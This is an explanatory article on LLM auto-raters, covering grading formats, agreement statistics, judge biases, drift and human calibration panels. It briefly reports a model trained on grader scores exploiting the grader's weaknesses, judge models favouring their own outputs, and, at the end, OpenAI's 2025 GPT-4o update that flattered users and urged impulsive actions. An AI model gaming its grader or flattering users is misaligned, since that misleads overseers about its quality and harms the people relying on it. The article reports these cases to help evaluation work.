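# Auto-raters in language model evaluation: how their accuracy drifts and why human panels still check them

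## What auto-raters do and where people come in

An auto-rater is a language model that grades the output of an AI system in place of a person. Many engineers call it an LLM (large language model) judge, and some call it an "autograder" or "model grader". The term also covers the grading prompt and the model's settings, because changing either can change the grades. Companies use auto-raters to grade chatbot replies, summaries, database queries and the work of agents, which are AI systems that act over several steps with software tools. In most of these tasks, a good answer can take many forms, so a simple program cannot check it.

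Auto-raters are attractive because they are fast and cheap. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which an auto-rater built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and human annotators graded the same 522 support cases. The auto-rater worked about fifteen times faster and beat the annotators on almost every measure, though a human expert auditor's labels still determined which grades were right. The research organisation RAND found in 2026 that its best auto-rater did as well as a small pilot group of non-expert graders, for several orders of magnitude less time and money.

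### One answer, from input to stored score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes a test in which a customer-service agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. The rubric, or written grading criteria, contains three statements: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on what the company's policy lookup returned.

In an invented example, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, the second in a month, and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the policy and finds that refunds take up to ten working days. It issues the refund, apologises, and tells the customer the money will arrive in three days.

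The evaluation software now assembles a prompt from a grading instruction, the rubric, the conversation and the record of the policy lookup. OpenAI's developer guide *Graders* describes this prompt as a template whose blanks the software fills in from each case, so thousands of cases are graded with the same wording. The auto-rater returns a verdict on each statement with a short reason. The reply passes on empathy and clarity but fails on grounding in the policy, because the policy gives ten days and the reply gives three. Ordinary code checks that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through, and that it stayed under the $100 limit in Anthropic's example.

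Then the software turns the verdicts into a number and stores it. If two of the three statements hold, the score might be 0.67, or a plain fail if the team requires all three. In OpenAI's version, the team sets a range and a pass threshold, and any grader output that is not a number counts as zero, so a garbled verdict gets the same score as a terrible reply. Anthropic suggests letting the auto-rater return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, which removes one source of bad verdicts. Most people who use the score later will see it as part of an average on a chart, and they cannot tell from that average whether a support supervisor would also have failed the kettle reply.

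### Grading formats

The kettle case is an example of single-output scoring, in which the auto-rater grades one answer by itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this format and two others. In pairwise comparison, the auto-rater receives one question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a worked answer to compare against. Teams can combine the formats.

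Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and an early Claude model in only 24%. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts matched.

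Giving an auto-rater a reference answer helps where it is easily misled. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer, even though GPT-4 had worked out that reference itself, separately.

Single-output scoring suits live traffic, where usually only one answer exists. Zheng and colleagues warn in passing that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends pairwise comparison or pass/fail as more reliable for evaluation. For training, OpenAI prefers a score that changes gradually, so that the training process can register small improvements.

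### From MT-Bench to the release pipeline

The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues did much to make auto-raters popular, though the models it tested are now outdated. The team wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. The study focused on helpfulness and largely left out safety.

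Auto-raters have since become routine. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 92% of teams used LLM judges in the automated pipelines that test and release their software. That figure is second-hand and deserves some caution.

In *Evaluation best practices*, OpenAI says that strong judges "like GPT-4.1" agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, as often as humans agree with each other. The sentence follows the abstract of the 2023 paper almost word for word but replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4.1, and the guide cites no measurement of the newer model. GPT-4.1 may well do as well or better, but the original study compared GPT-4's judgments with people's votes on answers from 2023 chatbots.

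### Where a wrong verdict is costly

A wrong grade does little harm until somebody acts on it, often by deciding whether to release a change. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software with a built-in AI agent, replays real user projects and grades the results against rubrics. This produces figures on quality, cost and errors in under six hours for each change of model. An auto-rater that is too lenient or too harsh towards a new model's style could lead such a team to ship a worse editor or reject a better one.

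Netflix uses auto-raters on live output, including the short messages that tell viewers why it recommended a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week experiment on the mobile app in which the system generated hundreds of thousands of these messages a week and auto-raters checked every one. A failed message went back to the generating model with the reason for its rejection, for up to three more attempts, and the system dropped it if it still failed. When tuning the auto-raters, the team gave catching bad messages three times the weight of passing good ones, because a bad message that passes reaches viewers, while a good one wrongly rejected is only rewritten or dropped. The team also treats a sustained fall in the share of messages that pass at the first attempt as a sign that the generating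 model has got worse, but this inference is safe only if the auto-rater's standard hasn't changed.

An auto-rater's errors can compound when its scores are used in training. OpenAI's *Graders* describes reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model using a grader's score as the reward. The model sometimes learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and then scores highly with the grader but poorly with human experts. OpenAI is closing its related evaluation and fine-tuning services. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the evaluation platform should shut down on November 30, 2026, and a post on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, gives January 6, 2027 as the last day existing customers can start fine-tuning jobs. Kong and colleagues also name training a model on auto-rater scores as a possible next step for their own auto-raters.

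*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) shows that a poor auto-rater can stay in service for a long time. The system turned plain-language questions into database queries, and an auto-rater made the final decision on whether each query correctly answered the question. Its verdicts affected a tool that about 30 analysts used every day, as well as the data for training in-house models. Nobody had measured how often it agreed with people. Analysts discovered the problem when they looked through the rejected queries and kept finding correct ones.

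Two authors then labelled 234 cases, mostly rejected ones. Their agreement with the auto-rater was 0.04 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a random sample of 200 cases it was 0.42, so the auto-rater was mediocre on typical cases and close to useless on contested ones. Much of the error arose because the auto-rater mistook legitimate codes in the data, such as "E" and "z", for "invalid grades" and rejected queries that included them, although no question required excluding them.

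### The human calibration panel

In that case people became involved by luck, but the developers' guidance calls for involving them deliberately. Anthropic advises calibrating model graders closely with human experts. OpenAI tells developers to collect answers of known quality, have experts grade them, and confirm that the model grader ranks them in the same order. Governments give similar advice. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It considers automated evaluation particularly valuable alongside periodic human review.

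A human calibration panel is a standing group of raters who do this work. Calibration here means checking an auto-rater against human labels and adjusting it, or its scores, accordingly. (In statistics the word often means something else, the matching of stated probabilities to frequencies.)

People first write a rubric and then label examples. At Netflix, in-house writing experts define the criteria and write the labelling guidelines, which serve as instructions for human raters and as the first draft of the auto-raters' rubrics. *Build an expert judge*, from Google's Chrome for Developers, suggests that experts label 30 to 50 examples as pass or fail and write down their reasons, ideally with an odd number of experts so that there is always a majority. Netflix began with about 900 labelled messages. Roughly 54% of them were failures, a much higher share than in its real output, because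 a team needs plenty of bad examples to test whether an auto-rater catches them.

Human raters also have to resolve their own disagreements. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes a panel of three contractors working for the software company Salesforce. Each scored the same five sessions alone, on eight dimensions. They then met with a moderator, discussed their differences, and agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric. After that, they rated 209 sessions without seeing the model's scores.

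Keeping the scores hidden from human labellers matters because seeing them can sway the labellers' judgment. When Zheng and colleagues showed labellers a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%. Chrome for Developers offers the option of having a language model write the first labels for experts to correct. This saves time, but the human check loses some of the independence that makes it useful.

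A standing panel repeats the check. During its experiments, Netflix drew about 300 fresh messages a week, had at least three people rate each, and took the majority label as correct. The auto-raters stayed within the range of the human raters throughout the five-week test. The weekly reading still turned up problems that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. When such a problem recurs, the experts revise the guidelines for both the human raters and the auto-raters.

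Many teams check their auto-raters against people only once. For *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), three experts rated 69 records of an agent's work without knowing the scores from what the paper calls its "autorater". The autorater agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The validation was careful, but it covered only one version of the autorater and one set of queries. Netflix considers it infeasible for people to review every output at its volume. The 300 messages they review each week are a small fraction of one percent of the total, which is enough to check the auto-raters but far too few to protect each viewer. Some matters may still need more human attention than a sample gives, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* singles out safety measures as needing human validation.

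Sources differ on when people should check an auto-rater again. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once the system is robust. Chrome for Developers advises a team to realign its auto-rater when it updates the underlying model or when the product's features change fundamentally. Kong and colleagues prefer a weekly schedule because the catalogue and the audience shift even without such events, and they write that "today's agreement says little about tomorrow's". They saw no drift in the five weeks they studied, so they base the weekly schedule on what they expect over longer periods.

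Suppose the company that sold the kettle compared its auto-rater with its supervisors last October, and the two agreed on nine replies in ten. This October the auto-rater's average score is the same. But since then the supplier may have replaced the model behind the auto-rater, the support agent may have changed its writing style, the refund policy may have changed, and the supervisors may have changed their view of what makes a good reply. Last year's agreement may therefore no longer be a good reason to trust today's score.

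## Measuring agreement between an auto-rater and people

The kettle seller's figure of nine replies in ten measures raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the auto-rater and the people give the same verdict. Teams often quote this measure because it needs no explanation. But an auto-rater that cannot recognise a bad output can still have high raw agreement, because most outputs of a working system are good and it can agree with people about nearly all of those.

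### A worked example

Suppose the seller's supervisors grade 1,000 replies and fail 100 of them. The auto-rater grades the same replies and fails 50, including 30 that the supervisors also failed. The supervisors therefore failed 70 replies that the auto-rater passed, the auto-rater failed 20 that the supervisors passed, and both passed the remaining 880.

| | Supervisors pass | Supervisors fail | Total |
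|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-rater passes | 880 | 70 | 950 |
| Auto-rater fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two sides agree on 880 passes and 30 fails, so raw agreement is 91%.

Some of this agreement would appear even if the auto-rater handed out its verdicts at random. The supervisors pass 90% of the replies and the auto-rater passes 95%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both sides would pass 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the replies, and both would fail 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 86%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, divides the agreement above chance by the largest gain over chance that was possible:

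κ = (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.36

The auto-rater covers a little over a third of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement.

Kappa still mixes two kinds of mistake, and sensitivity and specificity separate them. With "pass" as the positive verdict, sensitivity is the share of the replies people would pass that the auto-rater also passes, here 880 of 900, or 98%. Specificity is the share of the replies people would fail that the auto-rater also fails, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The auto-rater misses 70 of the 100 bad replies. (Some writers treat "fail" as the positive verdict, as a doctor treats finding a disease, and then the two names change places.)

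Two other invented auto-raters, grading the same 1,000 replies, show how differently the four measures behave.

| | Worked example | Passes everything | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed, of 900 | 880 | 900 | 725 |
| Bad replies failed, of 100 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 91% | 90% | 80.5% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 100% | 81% |
| Specificity | 30% | 0% | 80% |

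An auto-rater that passes every reply does no grading, yet its raw agreement is one point lower than the original's. The stricter auto-rater has the same kappa as the original and much lower raw agreement. It catches 80 bad replies instead of 30, but it also rejects 175 good ones instead of 20. Whether the original or the stricter one is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which neither raw agreement nor kappa measures.

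Real auto-raters can be just as lopsided. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a research summary from the National University of Singapore, 14 language models recognised over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. A model's Elo rating, which is based on its results in head-to-head contests, did not predict how well it caught mistakes, so a team can't assume that the highest-rated model will catch the most.

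Specificity is also the hardest of these figures to estimate precisely, because only the bad outputs count towards it. With 30 caught out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. If the supervisors had labelled only 100 replies and found ten bad ones, of which the auto-rater caught three, the interval would run from about 11% to 60%. This is a good reason to fill the labelled set with failures, as Netflix did. But changing the mix of good and bad replies also changes raw agreement and kappa. If the auto-rater from the worked example were given 500 good replies and 500 bad ones, its raw agreement would drop from 91% to 64% and its kappa from 0.36 to 0.28, although it would be grading exactly as before. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, provided the added failures are about as hard to spot as the ordinary ones, which is also why statisticians use them to correct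 an auto-rater's scores.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. The models were released between April 2024 (Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B) and March 2026. The study used existing labels from three public benchmarks and recruited no new human raters. It drew 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, which records human preferences; 350 items from JudgeBench, which has objectively correct verdicts in fields such as mathematics and coding; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

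For the agreement figures, every model judged every item once. On MT-Bench and JudgeBench, most of the models also judged each item three to five times in both orders, so the team could measure how much their verdicts changed. The team set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. It also switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so a judge that reasons before it answers might score higher or lower.

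On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human preference in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. GPT-4.1 matched people 83% of the time, a figure OpenAI's guide doesn't report, and its kappa was 0.45.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (A, B or a tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third. At that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure probably leaves out the comparisons people called a tie, while the kappa counts them. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues was 66%, which at one-third chance gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the new study's value. If so, ties and chance each account for roughly half of the gap.

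*Judging the Judges*, Soumik's comparison of ways to reduce bias in five judge models, reports a much smaller gap between raw agreement and kappa. Its best set-up reached 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.55, a difference of 16 points. Norman and colleagues also found an average gap of about ten points on RewardBench. Their advice to treat kappa as the main figure is still good, but the gap varies too much to justify subtracting 40 points from every raw agreement rate.

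The judges' ranking also depended heavily on the benchmark. Between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth of 21 to twentieth, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

Part of the reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 points of one another, so a tiny difference can move a model several places in the ranking. On JudgeBench they spread over 60 points. For example, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. The benchmarks also test different things. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, which can favor a wrong answer, while JudgeBench measures correctness. A good MT-Bench result would therefore be weak evidence that the kettle seller's auto-rater can notice a wrong refund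 date.

### Why a consistent auto-rater can still be wrong

Test–retest reliability costs less to measure than any of these because it needs no human labels. A team runs the auto-rater several times on the same outputs and checks whether the verdicts stay the same.

If an auto-rater passes a reply on Monday and fails the identical reply on Tuesday, one of the verdicts must be wrong, but consistent verdicts can be wrong too. The auto-rater in the worked example could grade the 1,000 replies again and produce the same 950 passes, including the same 70 mistakes. The one that passes everything is perfectly consistent. Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs removes random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias.

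Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, is one such leaning. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a fair judge should have chosen each position about half the time. The two models with the most consistent verdicts across repeated runs both missed that mark. Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but its choices were 19 points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away.

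Most of the other judges did much better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within half a point of an even split. Swapping the order of the answers changed an average of about 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, though it changed only about 2% of JudgeBench verdicts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Position bias now depends mostly on which model a team picks, and it arises only when the auto-rater compares answers side by side.

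Length bias is harder to assess, because the two studies that measured it disagree. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for every model) between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. Soumik used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash clearly preferred the longer answer (by 0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Soumik's design is the better test of padding, since it varies length on purpose. A correlation near zero is also a little odd, because fuller answers are often better, and even a fair judge should then favour them somewhat. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that the problem is solved.

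In Soumik's tests, style bias was larger than either of these. The judges mostly favoured answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose, with bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76, compared with at most 0.04 for position. Unlike position bias, a bias towards formatting or greater length could affect an auto-rater that grades one reply at a time, and comparing replies in both orders would not reveal it.

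Self-preference is the tendency of a model to overrate its own output. It is hard to prove, because a model that gives itself high marks may have written better answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses expert human ratings to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. With nine judges and more than 5,000 prompts and answers, it found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models from the same family. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the finding is still a reason for teams to be careful when the same company's models write the replies and grade them.

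### The alternative annotator test

A team can't tell from kappa and specificity alone how much agreement is enough, because people also disagree with one another. A kappa of 0.5 may be poor on one task and as good as any person could manage on another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether using the model is at least as good a choice as recruiting another human annotator.

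The test needs at least three people, who label the same 50 to 100 examples as the model. Suppose the auto-rater and three supervisors, Ana, Ben and Carla, grade the same 60 replies. The analyst first compares the auto-rater with Ana. For each reply, the analyst gives credit to whichever of the two is closer to Ben's and Carla's verdicts, or to both if they are equally close. Suppose the auto-rater gets credit on 52 replies and Ana on 50.

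The auto-rater's share of credits against Ana is 52 out of 60, or 87%. The analyst subtracts an allowance from Ana's share, because human labels are slower and more expensive to collect than a model's. A statistical test then checks whether the auto-rater's share is higher than this reduced figure by more than luck would explain. The analyst repeats the comparison with Ben set aside, and again with Carla. The auto-rater passes if it wins against at least half of the people. Its average share over all the comparisons is the "average advantage probability", the chance that its label is as good as or better than that of a randomly chosen annotator.

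If the model passes, the team may use it, with this prompt, in place of a person from this group to label more examples of the same kind. Passing doesn't show that the labels are correct. If the three supervisors are careless or disagree a lot, the test is easy to pass.

Rare failures can also let a useless auto-rater pass the test. In the seller's data, an auto-rater that approved every reply would match the supervisors' verdicts 90% of the time. If a typical supervisor matched those verdicts 95% of the time, the five-point gap would fall within a ten-point allowance, and the auto-rater could pass on a large enough sample. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for unbalanced labels, and a team whose system is mostly good should use it and report specificity as well.

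Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets of language and image tasks, using six models and four ways of prompting. Each dataset had between 3 and 13 annotators, ranging from crowd-workers to experts. At least one model passed with at least one prompt on nine of the ten datasets. Because this result reflects the best of many combinations, a team that picks a single model and prompt without testing them can't assume that its choice would pass. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did consistently better than open models such as Llama 3.1. Putting worked examples in the prompt generally helped, while step-by-step reasoning and combining several models brought no similar benefit.

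### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges that draws on many of these findings. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, a report for the trade publication IT Brief, describes a three-part method. First, teams should give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary, since large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Second, they should compare the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test set is good. Third, they should use more than one judge. Separate judges can each grade a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. Teams should also have at least two different models grade the same output and compare the results.

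The first two parts fit the evidence well, as long as teams don't assume that a steady score is a correct one. Splitting the criteria also makes sense, given how strongly formatting can affect a judge's scores. The case for comparing models is weaker. According to Lagonsin, Google suggests that consensus between models can help a team spot a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. If two models start to disagree, something has probably changed and a person should look. But two models that both overrate long, tidy answers will agree even when both are wrong. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* compared voting among models with a correction based on a small set of human labels, and the correction beat every voting method, even with the least human data it tried. This supports using model consensus to detect possible problems while still checking accuracy against human labels.

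Agreement figures also don't explain why an auto-rater and people differ. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese news report, describes another Google post from the same month, about testing a tool for coding agents. In a test with 11 prompts, the judge failed three runs that had met the criteria, because its prompt included only the agent's final answer. One criterion, for example, was that the agent should check a command before running it, which it could do without mentioning the check in its answer. A better judge model wouldn't have helped, since it would have lacked the same evidence. Google's remedy was to grade the record of the agent's actions. In the terms of the worked example, these errors lowered the judge's sensitivity, but somebody had to read the cases to find the cause.

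### What one check can say about later months

Agreement must be measured on human labels that the team hasn't already used to tune the judge. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* tells teams to refine the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match the human ones, and then to test it on new inputs. The second step is essential because, after enough rounds of refinement, high agreement on the original examples is almost guaranteed and may not carry over to new ones.

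A clean test supports a conclusion about the replies it sampled and others like them, graded by the same auto-rater and held to the same human standard. If the seller's auto-rater passes the alternative annotator test in October, statistics alone can't show that it would still pass in March, because the replies, the auto-rater or the human standard may have changed by then. A bigger sample in October wouldn't solve this problem. Norman and colleagues collected all 541,000 of their judgments within five weeks in March and April 2026. They call the results a snapshot because providers change the models they host, sometimes without telling anyone, and they haven't yet measured the same judges again.

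The October check is still useful in March as a baseline, especially if the seller kept the four counts from the first table as well as the overall result. Suppose the supervisors label another 1,000 replies and again fail 100, but the auto-rater now catches only 10 of those, down from 30. Its specificity has fallen from 30% to 10%. If it still wrongly rejects 20 good replies, raw agreement falls only from 91% to 89%, and the pass rate on the seller's chart rises from 95% to 97%.

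## Why a loss of accuracy can go unnoticed

A manager who watched only the rising pass rate in the March example would think the support agent had improved. The pass rate could also stay flat while the replies got worse, or fall while their quality stayed the same.

### Three things that can change

Judge drift is a change in how well an auto-rater agrees with the intended human standard, whatever the cause. Suppose the provider replaces the model behind the seller's auto-rater, and the new model misses a wrong refund date when the reply is polite. The verdicts change even though the agent writes the same kind of reply and the supervisors have the same standard as before.

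Product drift is a real change in the quality of the system the auto-rater grades. For example, the support agent might start skipping the policy lookup and guessing at refund dates. More of its replies would then be wrong, even if the auto-rater still spotted wrong dates as well as before.

Criteria drift happens when the people responsible change what they count as a good output. Suppose the supervisors decide, after a run of complaints, that a customer whose second kettle arrived cracked should be offered a different model as well as a refund. They would now fail replies that they passed in October, even though neither the agent nor the auto-rater has changed.

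One kind of drift can cause another. Criteria drift can cause judge drift if nobody adds the new rule to the rubric, because the auto-rater will then agree with the supervisors less often. Product drift can also cause judge drift if the agent starts making a kind of mistake that the auto-rater is bad at spotting. A team still needs to know what changed first, because an agent that guesses dates and a rubric that lacks a rule need different fixes.

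### One pass rate, several explanations

Let θ (the Greek letter theta) stand for the true pass rate, the share of replies that the supervisors would pass if they graded every one. The auto-rater's own pass rate, p, counts the good replies it rightly passes and the bad ones it passes by mistake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation in a form equivalent to this:

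p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true share of good replies, θ, is 0.80, and the auto-rater has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Out of 1,000 replies, 800 are good, and the auto-rater passes 720 of them. It also passes 40 of the 200 bad ones, for a total of 760 passes, or 76%.

Suppose the agent gets worse, so that θ falls to 0.70, while the auto-rater becomes more lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.68. The auto-rater passes 665 of the 700 good replies and 96 of the 300 bad ones. The pass rate is 761 out of 1,000, still about 76%.

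The worse replies would have lowered the pass rate to 69% if the auto-rater had not changed, but its extra leniency added seven points and hid the fall. Two changes will rarely cancel out so exactly, but even partial cancellation can shrink an alarming drop until it looks like normal weekly variation.

Criteria drift can go unnoticed without such a coincidence. Suppose that, among the first 1,000 replies, the supervisors' new rule leads them to fail 100 that they used to pass. The auto-rater, which still follows the old rubric, had passed 90 of those. Its verdicts don't change, so p stays at exactly 76%, but θ falls to 0.70 and specificity to 57%.

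| | At the start | Worse agent, more lenient auto-rater | Stricter supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate (θ) | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| Auto-rater's pass rate (p) | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Bad replies passed, per 1,000 | 40 | 96 | 130 |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad replies, so it is slightly higher in the second column than in the first, even though the auto-rater lets through more than twice as many bad replies. A team that collected new human labels but looked only at kappa would conclude that its auto-rater was fine.

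A fall in p is just as ambiguous. If p drops from 76% to 69%, the agent may have become worse, with θ down to 0.70, or the replies may be as good as before and the auto-rater stricter, with sensitivity 0.83 and specificity 0.87. *Who Drifted* (2026) warns that a monitoring system can then confidently report a decline in the product when only the auto-rater has changed. Its remedy is to have the current auto-rater regrade an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with frozen human labels.

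### Why more scores don't help

The equation has three unknowns (the true pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity), and the chart shows only p. A pass rate of 76% also fits a true pass rate of 65% (with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60) or 93% (with both at 0.80). No statistical method can determine from the verdicts alone which combination is correct. If the specificity in the second column were 68.3% instead of 68%, each stored verdict would have the same 76% chance of being a pass in both columns, so the two sets of records would have the same expected average and the same amount of random variation from week to week.

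Grading more replies makes the 76% look more trustworthy but doesn't correct the auto-rater's mistakes. With 100,000 graded replies, the margin of error is about a quarter of a percentage point, and this applies only to the auto-rater's pass rate, not the true one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations typically report the uncorrected figure without a confidence interval. Adding the usual interval would account for sampling error but not for the auto-rater's mistakes, which matter more here.

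*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that if an auto-rater grades each reply at least three times, a statistical model can in principle recover the true pass rate and both error rates without human labels. The model identifies two groups of replies that the auto-rater passes at different rates. It assumes that the auto-rater does better than chance, so the group passed more often is the good one.

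The simplest version also requires every bad item to have the same chance of passing at each rating. The paper's fuller model allows repeated ratings of one item to be correlated, but the analyst must still assume a particular form for the correlation. The method could easily fail with an auto-rater that overlooks wrong refund dates every time, since its verdicts on those replies look just like its verdicts on good ones. If its verdicts never varied, the extra ratings would add no information, and the first two columns of the table would again look the same.

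A majority vote over several ratings can even accept more wrong answers than a single rating does. In one set-up, the smallest model in that paper accepted 79% of wrong answers. If its ratings were independent, a majority vote of five would accept 93%.

Adding a second model creates a similar problem. Since at least Dawid and Skene's work in 1979, statisticians have estimated raters' error rates from the pattern of their agreements. The method usually assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose two auto-raters each miss 20% of bad replies. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same reply in only 4% of cases. If they tend to miss the same replies, that figure can rise to as much as 20%, and the method then overestimates their accuracy.

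*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that without the independence assumption, a panel of models can only narrow the true rate to a range, and only if the analyst has outside evidence about the models' accuracy. The range can be wide. Suppose earlier human labels showed that the seller's auto-rater had a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a specificity of at least 0.65, and both limits still hold. A measured pass rate of 76% would then fit any true pass rate from 63% to 84%, which includes both the 80% at the start and the 70% after the agent got worse.

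### Small groups and rare failures

A serious fall in quality can also leave the average almost unchanged if it affects few people. Suppose 5% of the seller's customers write in Spanish, and the true pass rate for their replies halves, from 80% to 40%. With the auto-rater from the first column, the overall pass rate falls by only 1.4 points, which is about the size of the random variation in a sample of 1,000 replies. Splitting the chart by language would reveal the fall if the auto-rater can tell good Spanish replies from bad ones. If it passes nearly all of them, the pass rate for Spanish will still look normal.

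Even a team that collects human labels can miss a loss of accuracy on rare failures. Suppose one reply in a hundred contains a serious error and people label 300 replies a week, so they find about three serious errors. If the auto-rater's chance of catching each one falls from 80% to 50%, it will still catch all three in one week out of eight. At 80%, it would miss at least one in about half of all weeks, so a single miss is weak evidence of a decline. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 39 serious errors from before the change and 39 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three a week, collecting them would take 13 weeks of labelling on each side of the change.

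Companies rarely publish the numbers needed to apply the pass-rate equation to a real failure. But first-hand accounts of three incidents from 2025 describe who noticed the problem and, in varying detail, what the automated checks had shown.

### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes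 prefer an agreeable answer.

Before the launch, results generally looked good in both offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update, and it chose to launch.

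Over the next two days it monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

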